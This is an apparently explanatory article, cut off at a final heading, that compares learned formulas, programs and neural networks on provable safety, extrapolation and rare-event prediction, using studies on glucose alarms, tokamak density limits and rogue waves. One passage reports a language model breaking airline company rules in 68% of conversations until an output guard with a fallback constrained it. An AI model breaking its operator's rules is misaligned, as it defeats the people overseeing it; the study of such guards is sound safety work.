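When x is between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so x^d is at least x^0.8. When x is above 1, a larger exponent gives a larger result, so x^d is at least √x. Multiplying by a number that is at least 1 can't make either result smaller. Fitting then set a to 1.11 and d to 0.503, close to the true values of 1.109 and 0.5.

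This order makes repairs easier, because the proof still holds if an engineer later refits the constants to new data and keeps them within their limits.

Banerjee and colleagues tested their system, SEVerA, on 35 tasks at two levels of noise. It found a verified formula for 33. PySR's formulas broke the requirements on the test data in 22 tasks. Those from LLM-SR, which also uses a language model, did so in 11 or 12, depending on the noise. On the tasks where another system met the requirements, SEVerA's average error was lower than that system's. With 5% noise, for example, it was 0.059, compared with 0.311 for PySR.

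The result is promising, but the comparison is narrow. PySR's error figures cover only the 13 tasks in which it happened to meet the requirements. The comparison leaves out a shape-constrained search like the one by Kronberger and colleagues, which would have been a closer rival. It also leaves out SEVerA's error on these tasks without the requirements, so the lower error may come from the language model's skill at proposing formulas.

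The guarantee also depends on axioms that the user supplies. The verifier cannot calculate powers or sines, so it relies on these axioms about them. This avoids undecidable questions, but a false axiom can lead to a false proof. According to one axiom in the paper, raising a real number x ≤ 1 to a larger exponent never gives a larger result. This is true for x between 0 and 1 but false for x = −2, since (−2)² is 4 and (−2)¹ is −2. The example above uses the axiom only where it is true, but elsewhere the verifier could use it to prove something false unless another rule excludes negative numbers.

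The system translates the verified program into Python before running it, and Banerjee and colleagues assume that the translation is correct. An auditor would have to examine the axioms and the translation as well as the formula.

### Can neural networks be proved safe too?

Safety properties can also be proved of many neural networks. Each unit in these networks returns zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged, so a solver can treat it as an if–else choice. This makes questions about these networks decidable, as they are for trees. In principle, a solver can answer a question exactly for such a network even when it can't for a short formula that contains a sine.

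The difficulty is the number of cases. The small network from the PySR comparison has 128 hidden units, so there are 2^128 combinations of "zero" and "unchanged". Many of them can't occur, and solvers eliminate others in large groups, but too many may still remain. Interval arithmetic avoids splitting the problem into cases by passing ranges through the network layer by layer. But every unit in a layer depends on the same inputs, so the problem with x − x keeps recurring and the bounds become very wide.

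Researchers have nevertheless proved useful properties of networks. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani report that Katz and colleagues verified safety properties of a 300-unit network in a prototype system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Specialised tools, such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN, have since handled much larger networks. According to Brauße and colleagues, most of these tools use rounded arithmetic, in which errors can quickly accumulate, while solvers with exact arithmetic are slower. Liu and colleagues showed in 2020 that networks can also be proved monotonic.

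It is therefore hard to say how much easier formulas are to verify. In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani noted that no established benchmark compared different types of model on both accuracy and proven safety requirements. The 2026 studies don't fill this gap. Kumar says networks are harder to verify than trees but doesn't measure the difference. A fair test would give a formula and a network the same data, safety properties and time limit.

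For some properties, a developer can check a network's outputs instead of analysing its insides. Banerjee and colleagues surround each network with a guard that makes the network produce another output if the first breaks a rule. After several failures, the guard uses a simple fallback that always obeys the rule. If the rule limits a number, the fallback replaces a value beyond the limit with the limit itself. The verifier has to examine only the guard and the fallback, so the proof holds for a network of any size.

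The SEVerA paper applies the same method to an 8-billion-parameter language model that handled airline customers' requests. Without a guard, the model broke company rules in 68% of conversations. With SEVerA it broke none, but it resolved only 53% of the requests, and about a fifth of the results came from the fallback.

A guard works when a single output is enough to show that a rule has been broken. It can force a glucose alarm to sound whenever the current reading is below 70, whatever the network predicts. It can't ensure that predicted risk rises with load, because checking that requires comparing the outputs for two inputs. It also can't make the network predict a dangerous fall in glucose 30 minutes before it happens.

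## Do formulas cope better than neural networks with unfamiliar inputs?

Suppose three models learn y = x² from data with x from 0 to 10, then predict y at x = 20. Symbolic regression recovers the formula and gives 400. A neural network that fits the curve with straight segments extends its last segment, which has a slope of about 20, and gives about 300. A decision tree gives about 100, because it returns the average of its highest group of training values.

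Which model is best depends on what the real system does beyond x = 10:

| Model | Prediction at x = 20 | Error if the curve continues to 400 | Error if the curve levels off at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 400 | 0 | 300 |
| Neural network | about 300 | about 100 | about 200 |
| Decision tree | about 100 | about 300 | about 0 |

A formula extrapolates well only if its form is right for the new inputs as well as the old ones. For example, a wind turbine's power output climbs steeply with wind speed until the generator reaches its rated power, and then the control system holds it there. A formula learned from calm months would therefore predict far too much power in a gale.

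### Why the data can't settle the form

The rule min(x², 100), which returns the smaller of the two values, fits every training point in this example exactly as well as x² does. Symbolic regression would select x² only because it is shorter, with three nodes instead of five.

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, describe extrapolation as ill-posed because infinitely many functions agree inside the training range and differ outside it. They therefore assume that simpler functions are more likely to be true, and they measure a function's simplicity by the number of bits needed to write down a differential equation it satisfies.

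This assumption has served physics well. Dakhmouche and Gorji give the example of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe both smooth and turbulent flow, whereas a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulent flow badly. But physicists derived those equations from the laws of mechanics, not by searching for a short formula in data on smooth flow, and have since checked them against many kinds of flow. A formula newly found by searching a hospital's records has no such derivation or testing to support it.

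Safety-critical systems are also likely to behave differently at the extremes, because engineers install relief valves, circuit breakers and automatic shutdowns, and doctors treat the sickest patients differently from the rest. A short formula fitted to data from normal operation would miss such a change, even if it fitted that data closely.

### What networks do outside the training range

A network's behaviour outside its training range depends largely on its activation function, the fixed non-linear function inside each unit. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks on x² for x from −3 to 3 and then looked beyond that range:

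- Units that return zero for a negative sum and leave a positive sum unchanged (ReLU) continue in a straight line. At x = 6, such a line gives about 27 instead of 36, and the gap keeps growing.
- Units with an S-shaped response (sigmoid) level off. This network levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the curve had only reached 9 at the edge of the training range.
- GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, also end up following straight lines. At x = 200, a network of this kind gave about 1,100, whereas the true value is 40,000.

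More data from the same range does not fix this. In another test, Rocha and colleagues raised the number of training points from 5 to 150 for a ReLU network of fixed size. Its error inside the range fell from 0.40 to 0.05, because the extra points allowed training to place the corners of its output more accurately. But the output was still made of straight pieces, so it could only continue in a straight line beyond the last corner.

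The same reasoning predicts where networks succeed. The function |x| is two straight lines that meet at zero, and a ReLU network trained on a range that includes this corner extrapolates it with almost no error. The training data must include every corner, though, so a network trained on three teeth of a 50-tooth sawtooth cannot reproduce the other 47.

Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that the output of networks with sigmoid or tanh units approaches a constant exponentially fast outside the training range. They argue that such networks extrapolate badly because all their parts are of the same kind, and they tested a more varied design that combines sub-networks of different depths. This design cut the error outside the training range from 1.17 to 0.08 on a sine wave, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on the tanh curve. The ordinary network already had a suitable form for the tanh curve because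 that curve levels off.

On real electricity data, the varied design cut the error from 15.0 to 11.5 in the shortest test window but only from 12.2 to 12.0 in the longest. Dakhmouche and Gorji compared these two networks only with each other, so their experiments are evidence that ordinary networks extrapolate badly, but not that learned formulas do better.

Large networks with many inputs, such as those that process images, often fail less visibly. Rocha and colleagues cite research by Kang and colleagues, who found that as inputs become less familiar, the predictions of such networks drift towards a constant close to the best single guess for the training data. Rocha and colleagues point out that this can be more dangerous than a wildly wrong prediction, because a plausible number arouses less suspicion. If a turbine bearing reached a temperature absent from the training data, such a network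 might output the average risk of failure, which would give the operator no reason to investigate.

### When the search finds the right formula, and when it doesn't

Rocha and colleagues also compared neural networks to a search for formulas. The true function was sin(x² + y²), and the 1,200 training points were between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre. The search recovered the function exactly, so its formula was also correct beyond the training points, at distances of 2.2 to 4 units.

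An ensemble of six networks had an error of more than 4 at those distances, although the true value always lies between −1 and 1. A model that always answered 0 would have had an error of at most 1 by any common measure. Disagreement among the networks also gave little warning. Engineers often treat such disagreement as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but here it was only about a quarter of the error.

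The researchers then removed sine from the list of operators and repeated the search, which returned a wrong formula without any warning. By a rough calculation from the published error, that formula still explained at least about 96% of the variation in the training data. The clinical formulas with logistic gates reached 82% at best, so a developer could easily have been satisfied with the wrong formula.

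In this test, the remaining error showed that something was missing, because the data had almost no noise and the correct formula had an error of about 10⁻³². In data from a plant with noisy sensors, an engineer might mistake the same error for noise.

Rocha and colleagues conclude from cases like these that a model predicts correctly outside its training distribution only if its calculation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. They call this criterion "not a theorem" and list results that would refute it, such as a network that kept matching a curved function exactly on inputs chosen to make it fail. The criterion explains the pattern of successes and failures well, but an auditor would struggle to apply it, because checking that a formula has the same structure as the process requires already knowing the process.

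A more practical check is to test on inputs outside the training range. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) treats a low error there as a sign that a search has recovered the true formula. For the turbine, a developer could set aside the records from the hottest days, train on the rest and test the formula on the hot days. This would expose many wrong formulas, but not those that fail only at temperatures above any in the records. In the x² example, a test on values from 10 to 12 would not reveal a curve that levels off at 15.

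Formula searches often produce formulas that fail on unfamiliar inputs. In the 2022 symbolic regression competition, most programs extrapolated badly even at the easiest level. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter from experimental quantum simulator data* (2026) used PySR to distil formulas from a neural network that analyses quantum experiments. For one task, which required a numerical output, no formula on the Pareto front was at once simple, accurate on familiar data and reliable on unfamiliar data. The choice of formula also depended on the operators the user allowed and the complexity penalty they set.

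The results were better for a classification task, which only required identifying a sample's phase of matter. A simple polynomial for the boundary between the phases worked in every unfamiliar case the researchers tried. An alarm may benefit in the same way, because it only has to identify which side of a limit an input is on.

### Sparse regions in six data sets

The x² and sine tests used data from known formulas. In *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2025) used six benchmark data sets, including two on wine. Genetic programming is known to produce formulas that can give extreme predictions where data are scarce. Shape constraints are one remedy, but Ramlan and colleagues instead tried filling the gaps with synthetic data.

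They treated the 10% of points in the sparsest regions as extrapolation. This is a looser meaning than prediction outside the training range, because it includes rare combinations of normal values, like the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The method has three steps:

1. Train one model, the teacher, on the real data.
2. Create 200 or 300 new inputs near the sparse points, and let the teacher predict an output for each.
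3. Train a second model, the student, on the real and synthetic data together, and compare its error with that of a student trained on the real data alone.

The teachers and students were neural networks, random forests (large collections of decision trees) and formulas from PySR. The synthetic points contain no new measurements, so a student can learn from them only what the teacher would predict.

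The gains were mixed. In sparse regions, the synthetic data lowered the error in 52 of the 96 combinations of data set, teacher and student, and 43 of those reductions were statistically significant. Formulas benefited somewhat more often than the other students. On the five data sets other than Gurson, their error fell in 25 of 40 combinations.

The paper is a corrected version of a workshop paper, but its text is still inconsistent about whether a positive percentage means a higher or lower error. The figures here follow its formula and results table, in which positive means lower.

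Ramlan and colleagues report only changes in error, so their results don't show directly whether formulas or networks predicted better. But we get a clue from what happened when each learned from the other. The table shows the change in error in sparse regions, for formulas that PySR selected by its score:

| Data set | Formula, after learning from a network | Network, after learning from a formula |
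|---|---|---|
| AF1 | 39% lower | 73% higher |
| AF2 | 50% lower | 408% higher |
| Pollen | 44% lower | 114% higher |
| Red wine | 31% higher | 22% lower |
| White wine | 17% higher | 17% lower |

On AF1, AF2 and Pollen, the networks were good teachers and the formulas were bad ones, which suggests the networks predicted better in sparse regions. The wine data suggest the opposite. On Gurson, learning from a network changed the formulas' error by only about 2%.

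One pairing of teacher and student helped on every data set. The teacher was the most accurate formula on PySR's list, and the student was a formula selected by score from a new search. The benefit was sometimes tiny, such as 0.7% on the red wine data.

Ramlan and colleagues suggest training formulas with and without synthetic data and keeping whichever is more accurate on familiar inputs. In their experience, that formula is almost always more accurate on sparse inputs too, but their table contains exceptions. On red wine, learning from a network lowered a formula's error on familiar inputs by 7% but raised it in sparse regions by 31%, so a developer who followed the advice would have kept the formula that was worse on unusual cases.

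### A guarantee for familiar inputs only

Mathematicians can prove limits on how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, prove one for formulas built as expression trees:

```
error on new data  ≤  error on training data
                      + C1 × R × G × √(s / m)
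                      + C2 × B × √(ln N / m)
                      + C3 × √(ln(1/δ) / m)
```

Here m is the number of training examples, s is the maximum number of nodes, and N is the number of different tree structures within the limits on size and depth. R limits how large the constants can be, G measures how much predictions change when the constants change, and B is the largest prediction allowed. The guarantee fails with probability at most δ, and C1, C2 and C3 are fixed numbers whose values aren't calculated in the proof.

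The first added term accounts for fitting constants, and the second accounts for choosing among many structures, one of which may fit the data by luck. Because ln N grows roughly in proportion to the maximum size s, halving s reduces both terms about as much as doubling the amount of data. This is a mathematical argument for keeping formulas short, even if nobody will read them.

The bound can be too loose to use. With 30 nodes, five operators and five inputs, ln N could be as high as about 145. With 100 training examples, √(ln N / m) is then 1.2. Error in the theorem ranges from 0 to 1, so if C2 and B were both 1, the bound would exceed the maximum possible error and be uninformative. With 10,000 examples, the same term falls to 0.12. Nomura and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be conservative, because it covers the worst formula within the limits, not just those a search is likely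 to find.

The theorem's assumptions matter more to an auditor than the numbers. It requires the training examples to be independent, and it covers only new inputs from the same distribution. In the x² example, it would limit the average error for new values of x between 0 and 10, but not the error at x = 20. It also assumes that predictions never exceed B, which is false for a formula that can divide by zero within the permitted range. Because the theorem limits only the average error, the error on a small group of inputs could still be large.

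### Programs that drive on new tracks

Several research groups have reported that programmatic policies handle unfamiliar inputs, such as those from a new environment, much better than neural controllers do. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined four of the papers reporting this and found that the comparisons had often put the networks at a disadvantage.

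Two of the papers, by Verma and colleagues, used a car-racing simulator called TORCS. An example program in their language targets an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. It adjusts the speed with a standard PID controller, which responds to the current gap between the actual and target speeds, the sum of recent gaps and the latest change. An engineer could check such a program in a few minutes.

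In the 2018 paper, neural controllers lapped their training tracks faster than the programs did, but the neural controllers all crashed on every new track, while the programs finished every track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks crashed because they had learned to drive too fast for sharper bends. Training rewarded a controller for speed along the track and penalized it for moving sideways and for being away from the middle. The researchers halved the reward for speed, left the penalties unchanged, and trained new networks.

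The table shows the average lap times in minutes and seconds. The original results for programs and networks come from three training runs each.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 | 76% of the 13 |
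| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 | 69% of the 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 | all 4 |

Neural controllers can therefore finish new tracks if their training rewards caution. But the cautious networks were hard to train. Only 13 of 30 training runs produced a network that could complete laps of G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 did so for Aalborg.

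A developer could discard the runs that failed on the training track, G-Track-1. Of the 13 networks that learned that track, three could not finish G-Track-2 and four could not finish E-Road. These networks are a bigger problem because nothing in their results on the training track distinguished them from the others.

Speed also probably doesn't fully explain the programs' success. On G-Track-1, the programs were 16 seconds a lap faster than the cautious networks, yet they finished both new tracks every time. But with only three runs, this could be luck. If each program had the same 10-in-13 chance as a cautious network of finishing G-Track-2, all three would finish about 46% of the time.

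Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs would also crash on new tracks if the search had made them as fast as the original networks, but they did not test this. If they are right, the programs were safer partly because the search was worse at maximising the reward, and a better search could remove that advantage.

### Larger grids and tighter parking spaces

The next benchmark, Karel, is a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Trivedi and colleagues trained programs and networks on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids and tested them on 100 × 100 grids. The programs could check only the cells around the robot, while one of the networks received the whole grid as input.

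Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, simple network the same narrow view as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The last action matters because a robot halfway up a staircase sees the same thing whether it is climbing or descending. Each entry below gives the average score on the small grids and then on the large ones, where 1 is the best possible:

| Task | Programs | Network with the whole grid | Small network with a narrow view |
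|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81, then 0.21 | 0.32, then 0.01 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, then 0.45 | 0.29, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, then 0.00 | 0.90, then 0.00 | 0.59, then 0.04 |

On large grids, the small network matched the programs on two tasks and clearly beat them on two more. Every method failed on Harvester. A more complex network with the narrow view and a built-in memory also did badly, so the narrow view alone was not enough.

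Seeing only the neighbouring cells helps because this input looks the same in a maze of any size. A robot can escape from many mazes by following the wall on its right, and to do so it needs to know only whether those cells are clear. A larger maze is a new kind of input for a network that takes in the whole grid.

Engineers can use the same idea with any type of model by choosing inputs that stay within the training range when conditions change. For the turbine bearing, they might replace the raw temperature with the difference between the bearing and air temperatures. In an unusually hot summer, the raw temperature could exceed anything in the records while the difference stayed normal. The engineers would still need to check that the bearing can withstand the higher temperature, because the new input doesn't show it.

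In the parking benchmark, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. The gap was between 12 and 13.5 units long in training, but only 11 to 12 in the test. The programs, from a method by Inala and colleagues, were sets of driving modes with simple rules for switching between them, such as changing direction when the car in front is closer than 0.3 units. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 programs and 15 networks and tried each from 100 starting positions:

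| Measure | Programs | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions solved, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Starting positions solved, tighter gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Controllers that solved all 100, training gaps | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Controllers that solved all 100, tighter gaps | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The networks succeeded slightly more often on average in tighter gaps. But an audit normally concerns one controller, and no sensible developer would submit one that often fails in training, so only those that solved all 100 training positions would be serious candidates. Two programs did this and also solved every tighter position, which none of the six networks with perfect training results managed.

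This is the best evidence for programs in the re-test, although it rests on eight controllers. The search for a program rarely succeeded, since 28 of the 30 runs produced one that could not reliably leave even the larger spaces.

### What Rajabpour and colleagues conclude about programs

Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that the gap between programs and networks on these benchmarks is smaller than researchers had thought. They attribute much of the programs' success to sparsity, meaning that a program uses only a few of the available inputs. A network normally uses all of them and can pick up accidental patterns, such as a link between the colour of the sky and a bend in the road. A developer can also remove inputs from a network, but has to know which ones.

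As the title of their paper suggests, they think programs may still have an advantage that the usual benchmarks are too easy to reveal. They recommend testing on tasks that require something hard for networks to learn, such as keeping an ordered list of places still to visit. They also say that programs are easier to understand and verify, but they base this on intuition and did not measure it.

One illustrative test used a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall doesn't work well. A neural controller with a memory scored 0.09 on 20 × 20 grids and 0.11 on 100 × 100 grids. The competing program came from FunSearch, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the better versions. After 21 rounds, FunSearch had produced breadth-first search, a standard method that explores all the cells one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on until it reaches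 the goal. This program scored 1.00 on both grid sizes.

The comparison is unfair to the network. The program received a complete map showing the walls and the goal, and it planned its whole route before moving. The researchers designed the task for a robot that senses only the cells around it, and they acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the ability to jump between distant cells, which such a robot lacks. The language model had also very probably seen breadth-first search many times in training, because introductory algorithms courses teach it. The program's result came from a single run of FunSearch, compared with 30 runs for the network.

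Computer scientists have proved that breadth-first search finds a route in any finite maze that has one, a guarantee that no test score can provide. An auditor who recognises the algorithm therefore needs to check only that the code implements it correctly. That check is still necessary, because the printed program contains a mistake. It starts its record of visited cells with the robot's row and column as two separate numbers, instead of the pair that identifies the starting cell, so the search can visit that cell twice. This wastes a little time but does not stop the search from finding a route, and tests that record only whether the robot reaches the goal would not reveal the mistake.

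## How do formulas and neural networks compare on rare, dangerous events?

Rare, dangerous events make up a small share of the data but cause most of the harm. Predicting them is different from extrapolating, because the inputs that precede them may look ordinary. For example, a glucose reading of 100 mg/dL is normal, and few people who have one are about to pass out. A model can therefore fail on the few dangerous cases even when their inputs are well within its training range.

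### How can a 99% accurate model miss every event?

Suppose 10,000 records of turbine bearings include 100 failures. Model A never predicts a failure. Model B catches 90 failures and raises 300 false alarms.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all records it gets right) | 99% | 96.9% |
| Detection rate (share of failures it catches) | 0% | 90% |
| False alarm rate (share of healthy records it flags) | 0% | 3% |
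| Precision (share of its alarms that are right) | no alarms | 23% |

Model A has the highest accuracy, even though it is useless. It is also the shortest possible formula, a single constant, so a search that rewards accuracy and brevity will tend to favour it.

Developers can correct for this by changing the error measure or the data. A common method is to discard ordinary cases at random until events make up half of the training set. The test set still has to keep the natural proportions, because precision depends on how common the events are.

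### An evolved alarm for low blood glucose

De La Cruz, Garnica and colleagues balanced their training data this way in *Explainable hypoglycemia prediction models through dynamic structured grammatical evolution* (2024). They used data from 24 patients at a Spanish hospital to build models meant to warn people with type 1 diabetes before their glucose fell below 70 mg/dL. The inputs were glucose sensor readings from the previous two hours, together with heart rate, steps and calories burned from a smartwatch.

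The study used a form of grammatical evolution that keeps a separate list of numbers for each rule of the grammar, so changing one number alters less of the formula. Fitness was the average of accuracy and F1, so a formula that never warned would have scored badly.

The paper prints one of the resulting rules, which warns a particular patient 30 minutes ahead if both of these conditions are true:

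```
2·g − g10 − s15/g5 < 86.861
c − c60 − 0.934/c60 < 1.654
```

Here g is the current glucose reading, and g5 and g10 are the readings from five and ten minutes ago. s15 is the steps recorded 15 minutes ago, and c and c60 are the calories burned now and an hour ago.

The first condition makes sense. Since 2g − g10 is the same as g + (g − g10), the condition is met when the current reading plus the change over the last ten minutes is below about 87. If glucose is 100 now and was 115 ten minutes ago, the result is 85, so the condition is met. Steps make little difference, because even 300 steps would lower the result by only about 3.

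The second condition is more worrying, because it blocks the warning whenever the patient is burning many more calories than an hour ago. If c60 is 1.2 and c is 8, the left side is about 6, and the patient gets no warning however low their glucose is, even if they are at 60 mg/dL and falling and have just started to run. The condition is also undefined if the watch recorded zero calories an hour ago, perhaps because the patient had taken it off.

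De La Cruz and colleagues find the second condition interesting. In this patient's training data, lows did not follow a sudden rise in calories burned, and the researchers suggest that the rise might reflect waking up, movement or stress. But they also warn in their introduction that exercise can cause low glucose and that people can mistake the symptoms for ordinary exertion. As in the asthma case, a neural network could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

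### How well did the glucose rules work?

These are the approximate rates for the evolved rules:

| Warning time | Low readings detected | Other readings correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% | 92% |
| 60 minutes | 85–90% | 82–85% |
| 90 minutes | 80–85% | 75–80% |
| 120 minutes | 70–82% | 70% |

At 120 minutes, rules evolved for one patient detected 82% of low readings, while a single rule for all the patients detected 70%.

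The paper does not give the precision (the share of warnings that are correct), but we can estimate it. Some patients spent less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL, and others more than 20%. For someone at 4%, 1,000 predictions made 30 minutes ahead would include 38 correct warnings and 77 false ones. At 120 minutes ahead, a personal rule would give about 33 correct warnings and 270 false ones, and many people would switch off an alarm that was wrong so often.

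De La Cruz and colleagues also compared their rules with other methods; they say eleven but list ten. The evolved rules were among the most likely to rank first at the shorter warning times, but methods that combine many decision trees did best at the longer ones. They report the results only as a ranking, so we can't tell how many more lows the best methods predicted. The only neural network they tested was small, with a single layer of 100 units. They cite recurrent networks, which are better suited to sequences of readings, but did not test one.

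The test was probably too easy because the researchers assigned individual readings at random to training (70%) or testing (30%). The readings came every five minutes, and neighbouring ones are nearly identical. For a test reading in the middle of a low, there is a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) that at least one of the two adjacent readings was in the training data. This may have helped the tree ensembles more than the evolved rules, because a large ensemble, unlike a two-line rule, can memorise individual episodes. Splitting the data by date would have avoided the problem.

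The detection rate also counts readings instead of episodes. If a low lasts for an hour, many of its readings come after the patient's glucose has already fallen below 70, and a sensor would catch those without a prediction rule. The patient needs a warning before the low starts, and the paper doesn't report how often the rules gave one.

### What does a better detection rate cost?

A developer can usually catch more events by accepting more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. *Collisionality scaling of the tokamak density limit* (Maris, Rea and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates at two settings for a failure that can end an experiment in a fusion reactor.

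A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped reactor that holds a very hot gas, called a plasma, in a magnetic field. Denser plasma produces more fusion power, but if it becomes too dense, its edge cools abruptly and the reactor loses heat or the plasma becomes unstable. Operators usually estimate this density limit with the Greenwald formula, which divides the electric current in the plasma by the cross-sectional area π·a², where a is the plasma's minor radius. The formula is a rule of thumb, and the true limit differs from it by 50% or more in some conditions.

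Maris and colleagues collected 325 discharges (single runs of a reactor) that reached the limit and 4,359 that stayed stable, from five tokamaks. They used a linear support vector machine, rather than genetic programming, to find the straight boundary that best separated the two groups, and set it up so that the boundary was a product of powers of the inputs. They added one input at a time, keeping the one that improved the separation most. This selected three quantities measured near the plasma's edge: how often particles collide, the pressure relative to the magnetic field, and the safety factor, which describes how the field lines twist.

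Theorists had predicted that the product of these three quantities would mark when trouble begins. Maris and colleagues therefore tested the product with no fitted exponents and found it as accurate as the best fitted version. The numbers of discharges in the table are calculated from their percentages.

| Setting | False alarms, Greenwald formula | False alarms, new formula |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 95% of density limits | 27.0% (about 1,177 discharges) | 16.6% (about 724) |
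| Detects 90% of density limits | 22.2% (about 968) | 8.6% (about 375) |

At the second setting, the new formula raises about 350 fewer false alarms than at the first but misses 16 more density limits. Which setting is better depends on how much damage a missed event does. ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, requires 95% detection for a related kind of failure.

This is good evidence that the new formula is better than the old one. It doesn't show how either compares with a neural network, because Maris and colleagues did not test one. They also left out discharges whose failure they could not clearly attribute to density, so an operator could see different error rates in daily use.

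The choice of formula matters most for machines that don't exist yet. ITER's planned density is 85% of the Greenwald limit, a level at which existing tokamaks have sometimes failed. The new formula predicts that the same plan is far from danger, so an operator who trusted it could run the reactor at a higher density. However, ITER is larger than any of the five machines, so this prediction is an extrapolation, and Maris and colleagues advise caution. The theory behind the product is a better reason to trust the formula for ITER than its fit to past data.

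### Estimating a risk when nobody can predict the event

Some events, such as rogue waves, are too irregular for a yes-or-no alarm to make much sense. A rogue wave is one whose height from crest to trough is more than twice the significant wave height, a standard measure of how rough the sea is. In *Machine-guided discovery of a real-world rogue wave model*, Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (2023) set out to estimate the probability of such a wave from the state of the sea.

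The data came from 158 buoys, mostly off the coasts of the United States. The combined measurements form 12.9 million records of about 100 waves each and include over 100,000 rogue waves. Roughly one wave in 13,000 was a rogue wave, so a model that never predicted one would be right for more than 99.99% of waves.

The researchers trained 24 neural networks with different inputs and judged them on more than accuracy. They retrained each network on parts of the data, such as winter or shallow water, and measured how much its predictions changed. A network that has learned real causes should change little. The more complex networks generally predicted better but also changed more, so the researchers chose a compromise with five inputs. They then used PySR to distil it, and picked a formula from PySR's list by hand. Apart from rounding, its terms are:

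```
ln p = −12 + 3.8·r − 0.5·ln(d) + 66·s² − √s + 0.23·s/(h·b)
```

The probability that any one wave is a rogue wave is p. The most important input is r, which measures how closely the height of a crest matches the depth of the neighbouring trough. The other inputs are the spread of wave directions in radians (d), wave steepness (s), water depth divided by wavelength (h), and the range of wave frequencies (b).

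Anyone with a calculator can check the formula against the network. For one of the most dangerous seas in the paper, r is 0.88, d is 0.227, s is 0.008, h is 0.6 and b is 0.14. The formula gives a probability of 0.00034 that a given wave is rogue, and the network gave 0.00033. If a wave passes every ten seconds, the network's figure means about an 11% chance of at least one rogue wave in an hour. In the safest seas, where the network's probability was 0.00001, the chance is about 0.4%.

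### What readers found in the wave formula

Häfner and colleagues read their formula term by term. The first part, −12 + 3.8r, is almost the same as −12 + 4r, which an existing theory of wave heights gives when r is close to 1. They had not given PySR that theory, so the match is a reason to trust this part of the formula.

The logarithmic term, −0.5·ln(d), grows without limit as d approaches zero, where all the waves travel in the same direction. The data contained almost no seas with d below 0.2, so testing could not have exposed this fault. The researchers suggest replacing the term with (1 − d)/(1 + d), which differs from it by about 5% over the range in the data and stays finite at zero. They found a fault outside the training range by reading an evolved formula, and could repair it without retraining anything. However, they had developed the formula themselves, so this was not an independent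 audit, and nobody was yet relying on the formula at sea.

The sign of the last term also needs checking. The paper's discussion lists the term as positive, which makes steeper waves more dangerous in shallow water. But the network had learned the opposite, probably because steep waves break there before they can grow. Häfner and colleagues say that the formula reproduces the network's behaviour, so the list may be missing a minus sign. An auditor would have to check the code to find out which sign is correct. At the depth in the example above, either sign gives nearly the same probability, so a successful check by hand there doesn't show that the sign is right.

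### Did the formula predict as well as the network?

The network scored slightly better than the formula in every group of test data, which came from buoys that weren't used to develop either one. Both beat the existing theories in every group except one, shallow-water seas with sharp crests and long, flat troughs. The formula's probabilities were typically off by about 15%, judging from its published calibration error of 0.14 on a logarithmic scale. That is an acceptable error for a rule that fits on one line, although the researchers needed the network to find it.

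The formula also did better than the theories on a test group that contained only rougher seas, with a significant wave height above 3 m. This matters because a rogue wave is defined relative to the significant wave height. The data include seas where that height is only 1 m, so a 2.1 m wave counts as rogue but is no danger to a ship.

Häfner and colleagues say the model may underestimate the risk in some places. They had little data on local winds, currents or the shape of the seabed, which can matter a great deal at a particular site. Their method also assumes that rogue waves occur independently, which is wrong for seas where large waves travel in groups. The formula may also reflect errors in the buoys' sensors.

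Later research has used neural networks for a harder task, warning of individual rogue waves. Thomas Breunung and Balakumar Balachandran (2024) trained networks on buoy records and report that the networks predicted about 75% of rogue waves one minute ahead and 70% five minutes ahead. A formula based on the general state of the sea can't warn of individual waves, because its risk estimate stays the same until the sea changes.

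The two results are complementary, since a ship's captain could use one to choose a route and the other to brace for impact. But rogue waves are so rare that it is hard to warn of individual ones reliably. If a wave passes every ten seconds, about one minute in 2,150 contains a rogue wave. If a network flagged 75% of those minutes and raised a false alarm in 10% of the others, only about one alarm in 290 would be correct.

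### Aiming at the bad end of the range

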